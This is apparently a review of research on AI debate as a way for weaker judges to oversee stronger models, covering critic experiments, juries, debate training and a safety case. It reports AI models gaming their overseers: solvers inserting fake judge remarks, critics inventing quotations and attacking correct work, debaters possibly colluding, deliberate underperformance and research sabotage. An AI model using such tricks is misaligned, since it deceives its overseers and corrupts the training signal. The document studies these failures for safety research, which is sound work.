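| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4, could be chance |
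| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, could be chance |

The stronger model solved the problems better than its judge in all five pairings, so that advantage alone cannot explain why the critic helped in only three. Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for a critic to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. This is a different skill from solving problems, and in the last two pairings the critic was no better at it than the judge was alone.

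The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic claims. Suppose a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge can trace what the program does with an empty list, or it can just write that the critic has raised a serious concern. In the three successful pairings, at least 91% of the correct verdicts in full debates came with the judge's own checking. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% when only the proposer spoke to 31% when a critic joined in. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have led these two judges to check less.

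Each of the five pairings met both conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. It also does not show how much the judge contributed. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after seeing the criticism was within three points of the critic's own, so copying the critic's answer, or asking the critic directly without a judge, would have worked about as well. The judge's checking becomes essential when the critic may be lying or trying to win, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win.

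Even so, with the critic's help, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. Mock jurors who heard an opposing expert, by contrast, grew sceptical of both sound and flawed testimony. This may be because the judges could check the objections more easily. A judge can work through a counterexample to a program in a few steps, but a juror who hears that a study has a poor control group has no similar way to test the objection.

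Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who read only that message gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Debates could therefore be shorter and less expensive to run. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that most of debate's advantage comes from hearing a second adviser at all. It may not hold for debaters in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a reply to the critic helped, especially with a weaker judge.

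### A wider gap between judge and debaters

Elasky and colleagues' judges were only moderately weaker than the models they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success changes as this gap grows. They had many pairs of models act as debaters and judge, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a judge rated J beats debaters rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D−J)/400)). They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. People prefer a model rated 400 points higher about ten times in eleven.

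Models with more general ability were better judges, but they were no harder to judge when they debated. This held for questions about common misconceptions, reading comprehension and a set of logic problems. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat, because a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent. On this evidence, strengthening both debaters together poses little risk to a judge of fixed ability, but it also does little to help a weak one.

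They then estimated what would happen in a chain of supervision, where a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which in turn judges a stronger one still. The chain fails if any step fails. Even with the best number of steps, they put debate's chance of success across a total gap of 400 points at 51.7%, the highest of the four oversight games in the paper. But a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time in a debate and almost never in the other games, so debate leads mostly because it offers only two answers. The estimate is an extrapolation from straight lines fitted to the ratings, not an observed result. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

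### Would a jury do better?

Courts seldom let one layperson decide a serious criminal case, and an AI debate doesn't have to rely on a single judge either. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argued that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

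Whether a jury helps depends on how far the jurors share their errors. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of all questions, but only 20% of the time on the other quarter, where some misleading argument appeals to nearly everyone. She is right 65% of the time overall. If seven such judges vote and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right 97% of the time on the first group of questions and 3% on the second, or 73% overall. The average improves, but a liar who can steer the debate towards the second group now wins 97% of the time instead of 80%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore thought it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could reach, as well as typical ones. Diversity helps because a misleading argument is less likely to appeal to jurors who think differently from one another.

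In the human experiment, the researchers combined the verdicts of people who had read a debate into 72 group votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest improvements in the study, but voting added very little to them. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, only about one point below the simple majority vote. Three independent voters of that ability should reach about 67%. The shortfall could come from shared errors or, with so few groups, from chance.

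Discussion did not help human judges either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they discussed a debate in small groups and 62.2% after. When each person deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could also be due to chance.

The experimenters ran larger tests with panels of three or seven AI judges. Voting gave no reliable improvement, and seven judges did no better than three. The design made this likely, because half of the panels had a majority with a planted false belief, and a vote can only preserve the majority's belief. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. Many criminal juries also have to reach a consensus, but designers of AI debates would do better not to copy this requirement.

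Mixed panels behaved differently. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed sides during a discussion that did not require consensus.

| Panel | Minority judge was right and gave in | Minority judge was wrong and was corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
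| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies of the same model, judges with the right answer were more likely to abandon it than judges with the wrong answer were to correct it. In mixed panels the reverse was true, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Still, it gives some support to Voudouris and colleagues' advice, and it suggests that identical jurors, like identical debaters, tend to miss the same mistakes.

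### How much a judge has to check

Another way to deal with a weak judge is to give her less to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines a question's debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

The number of bits the judge must read cannot be very small. Each bit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so with ℓ bits she can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places in all. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, she must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be at least 20. A judge who tosses coins to decide where to look, and who may be wrong a third of the time, still has to read at least 17. Surprisingly, the judge rarely needs many more bits than this minimum, and 23 are enough for a computation of a million operations.

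The judge checks only the operation that Bob has challenged, so her random mistakes do not build up. If she rules correctly on a disputed step 99% of the time, her verdict is right 99% of the time, however long the computation was. If she checked 100 steps herself, a mistake about any of them could mislead her. This is the strongest argument that a weak judge can supervise strong debaters.

This works only if the judge herself checks the step Bob has challenged, which Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful judges often failed to do. The judge in the theorem always checks, so Alice wins if Bob has objected to a sound step. If the judge accepted objections on trust, an honest Alice would lose whenever Bob made one up, and if she ignored them, she would let every lie through. The step must also be one she can check, such as an elementary operation in a computation, rather than a claim like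 "this witness had a stronger motive."

The small number of bits also depends on Bob having found the mistake. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited ability, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds when their ability is limited or when some steps require a human value judgment. Li and colleagues showed that if Bob cannot find the mistake in an argument whose steps must all hold, the number of human judgments needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. They defend their ban on such fragile arguments partly by arguing that, when people may disagree about each step, a conclusion that one wrong step can overturn deserves suspicion.

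## Does the advantage survive when debaters are trained to win?

In most experiments so far, researchers told a model to argue for an answer, and the judge's verdict had no effect on how it argued next time. OpenAI proposed debate as a training method, in which the debaters learn from every verdict. Unlike a barrister, who faces a new jury in each case, a model in training argues before the same judge repeatedly and gets a little better at whatever that judge rewards.

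Researchers usually train debaters with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a problem, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Random errors by the judge mostly cancel out, but if she tends to believe answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. In debate, it is called judge hacking.

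Training can quickly make a rare trick common. Suppose a model uses a trick in one answer out of 1,000, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5 because the judge favors it. The trick will appear in about half of the answers after 17 rounds and in more than 99% after 30. Someone who tested the model on 300 questions before training would probably not have seen it.

In self-play, the opponent is learning too. If Alice starts to win with a trick, Bob gains by exposing it, so the trick may stop working. But Bob argues before the same judge and can learn tricks of his own.

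### Training debaters on hidden stories

Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023 but found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. The first success came a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Researchers at New York University trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made it favour the one that left the judge more confident in that side. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

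After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant grew repetitive, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had appeared in its first. The researchers also showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. Its rankings of the debaters almost matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the debaters learned to persuade judges in general, while the consultants partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

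These results are encouraging, but the training was brief, and a debater who can read a story hidden from the judge can easily improve by quoting more of it. Training is a harder test when the judge can see everything.

### Training on mathematics before a weaker judge

A Google DeepMind team ran such a test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge provides the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

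The team compared three kinds of training:

- Alice writes a solution, and the judge alone decides whether her final answer is right.
- Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and then the judge decides.
- Alice writes a solution, and a program compares her answer with the true one. This shows roughly the best result that training could achieve.

In the first two kinds of training, the team used the true answers only to measure progress. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both.

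When Alice trained with the judge alone, her accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. She had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. The team also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information). The correlation fell steadily with the judge alone and held up much longer with Bob.

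This stability matters more than the two extra points. Developers would use debate on tasks where nobody knows the true answers, so they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training then.

The team counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates how certain the two-point gain is. It also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes slow Alice's learning, which might delay reward hacking even without a critic. Training with the judge alone at the same slow rate would show how much of the stability comes from Bob.

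Other results suggest that the criticism itself does matter. Extra turns, for example, helped a weakened judge more. In another test, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions with no critic, and reward hacking came faster than when it saw one solution at a time. In the story experiments, hearing two advisers who never answered each other had provided most of debate's benefit. Those advisers had to give different answers, which the two solutions did not, but the result still suggests that what helps an untrained judge may not protect it during training.

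### What Bob learned

After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first solution. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compared Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers. His criticism is useful because Alice becomes more careful when she expects it, which is a different reason for having a partisan than Devlin's. Similarly, the police Freedman described began recording drug purchases after defence lawyers won four acquittals.

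The reward made Bob partisan, even though the team's standard prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. Some of his criticism was useful, such as pointing out steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to announce catastrophic mistakes. When arguing to the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

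The team also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. The training reward soon overrode this instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. The team called this a relatively mild test because an aim a model learned earlier might be harder to remove than one given in a prompt.

The good results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew long and the judge favoured length. Bob won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team concluded that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

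The limits have a drawback, because Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a weak judge. The team could confirm that the limits worked by checking Alice's answers against the true ones, but a developer without true answers would find it much harder to know which restrictions to impose, particularly if the judge's weakness were less obvious than a preference for length.

### When the critic wins too often

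*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to criticize nearly every solution in emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

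It may seem odd that a solver can improve while the judge gets worse. But training depends on how much more reward a correct solution earns than a wrong one, not on how often the verdict is right. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and compare three judges:

| | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Verdict is right | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whom the solver has hacked | 90% | 85% | 75% | 5 points |
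| Judge whom the critic has partly hacked | 30% | 5% | 43% | 25 points |
| Judge who always sides with the critic | 0% | 0% | 20% | none |

The second judge is wrong more than half the time, but she gives the solver a much stronger incentive to be correct than the first judge does. The third judge gives the solver nothing to learn from. This probably explains why Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

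Several design differences could explain why the two experiments had different results. The DeepMind team pointed out that the other experiment's starting model could already solve most of its easier problems. If 95% of solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most one debate in twenty, so a critic can win more only by attacking correct solutions. In DeepMind's experiment, about a quarter of Alice's answers were wrong even at her peak, so Bob had many real mistakes to find. The other experiment also limited the debaters' private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, which gave the critic less room to look for a real flaw. DeepMind also used more capable models and updated the whole network during training.

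Nobody has varied these features one at a time. The word limit looks most important, because DeepMind's own Bob dominated in much the same way without one.

### Does the critic have to learn?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training without changing any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers imitated a solver trained to win by taking the solution the judge rated highest out of up to 20, and a trained critic by taking the most damaging of ten critiques. This method, called best-of-N sampling, let them strengthen each side separately. The main tests covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with a weaker model as judge.

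Without a critic, choosing the judge's favourite solution lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on average. It did help on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques contained an input that made the program fail. The researchers cautioned that their method was too noisy to detect small benefits and left open whether strengthening the critic is useful.

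The experiment did not measure how much partisanship adds, because it had no neutral reviewer. It compared a critic told to attack with one also selected for winning. Even the ordinary critic was partisan, since its instructions forbade it to concede that a solution was correct. In a follow-up analysis posted under the results, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while singling out the harshest helped much less. As in the receipt example, adding searchers may help more than making them more zealous.

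DeepMind, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that critics that did not learn gave results no better than the judge alone, and concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible. A solver that trains for a long time against an unchanging critic can learn what that critic always misses, just as it can learn a fixed judge's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's solver only chose among solutions to one problem and carried nothing over to the next, so it could not learn a trick that works across problems. A fixed critic might therefore be enough at first and fail later. A long training run against a fixed critic, with the same word limits as DeepMind's, would test this.

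### Rewarding victory or the right verdict

An experiment from the previous year comes closer to isolating the effect of wanting to win. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, had models argue for opposite answers about stories that the judge couldn't see. They did not train the models, but evolved the instructions that told them how to argue. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the worst half of each family, and a model wrote variations on the rest. (In one family, kept as a control, they discarded the best half instead.)

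In one version, a prompt did well if it won debates. In the other, two prompts did well as a team if the judge chose the right answer. Everything else stayed the same. This resembles the comparison that Devlin's argument requires, between two partisans and two neutral searchers who start from opposite ends. However, the debaters had the whole story, so they did not need to search.

Reedi and colleagues focused on the gap between accuracy on the questions used to evolve the prompts and accuracy on new ones. Rewarding victory produced a smaller gap than rewarding the right verdict in 83% of the conditions, by up to 13.94%. But a gap can be small because the prompts did worse on the original questions, and rewarding the right verdict often did give higher accuracy on those. Some sets also had only three or five questions, which are easy to overfit. On new questions, prompts evolved to win often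 matched or beat the others. This finding is more useful than the gap because developers can reward victory without knowing the right answer, and it suggests they may lose little accuracy by doing so.

DeepMind's results suggest another reason for caution. The reward Alice earned from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than the reward from an answer checker. The team suggested that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, so tricks that exploit them would keep working, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Reedi and colleagues' evidence is more reassuring because they measured the judge's accuracy on new questions, not just the debaters' success. But deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations of their example run, and they advised against rewarding persuasion alone.

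### What a safety case would need

In 2025, UK AISI set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. It sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument makes four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing strategy.
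- At that equilibrium, the system is wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate at that level.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

For the last claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, on average at most 1% are bad, and sabotaging the research would take 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent that behaved badly throughout one run in a hundred would also have an average error rate of 1%. The developer therefore has to retrain the agent often enough to interrupt a bad streak. UK AISI would also reset the data centre between runs so the agent could not build up a plan across them.

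Even if the judge makes no systematic mistakes, the safety case needs several other assumptions, and the training experiments are relevant to only some of them.

| Assumption | What the training experiments show |
|---|---|
| Training finds strategies close to the best available | In DeepMind's debates, neither side clearly improved after about 40% of training. They may have reached a good equilibrium or simply got stuck. |
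| The debaters do not avoid successful strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Alice abandoned an instruction to give wrong answers, but she had no aim of her own to protect. |
| Liars cannot win with obfuscated arguments | No direct test. |
| Small errors in judgment do not change the conclusion | No test. |
| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Some support from mathematics, which suits this kind of argument unusually well. |
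| Training continues during use and keeps up with new kinds of task | No test. DeepMind's new problems came from the same collection as the old ones. |
| A few mistakes can do only limited harm | No test. This depends on where the developer uses the system. |

UK AISI regards the second assumption as a major gap, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found early signs that weaker judges and longer debates slow the correction of deliberate underperformance. The safety case is also written for a particular set of rules, prover-estimator debate, which none of the training experiments described here used. Guan and Hou have begun to test those rules with reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails*.

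UK AISI acknowledged that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. DeepMind's word limits add another problem, because the safety case relies on a proof that honesty is the best strategy in the game the debaters actually play. The existing theorems don't describe a game in which Bob has only 150 words to explain a mistake, and a debater might win that game with a lie that takes 200 words to expose.
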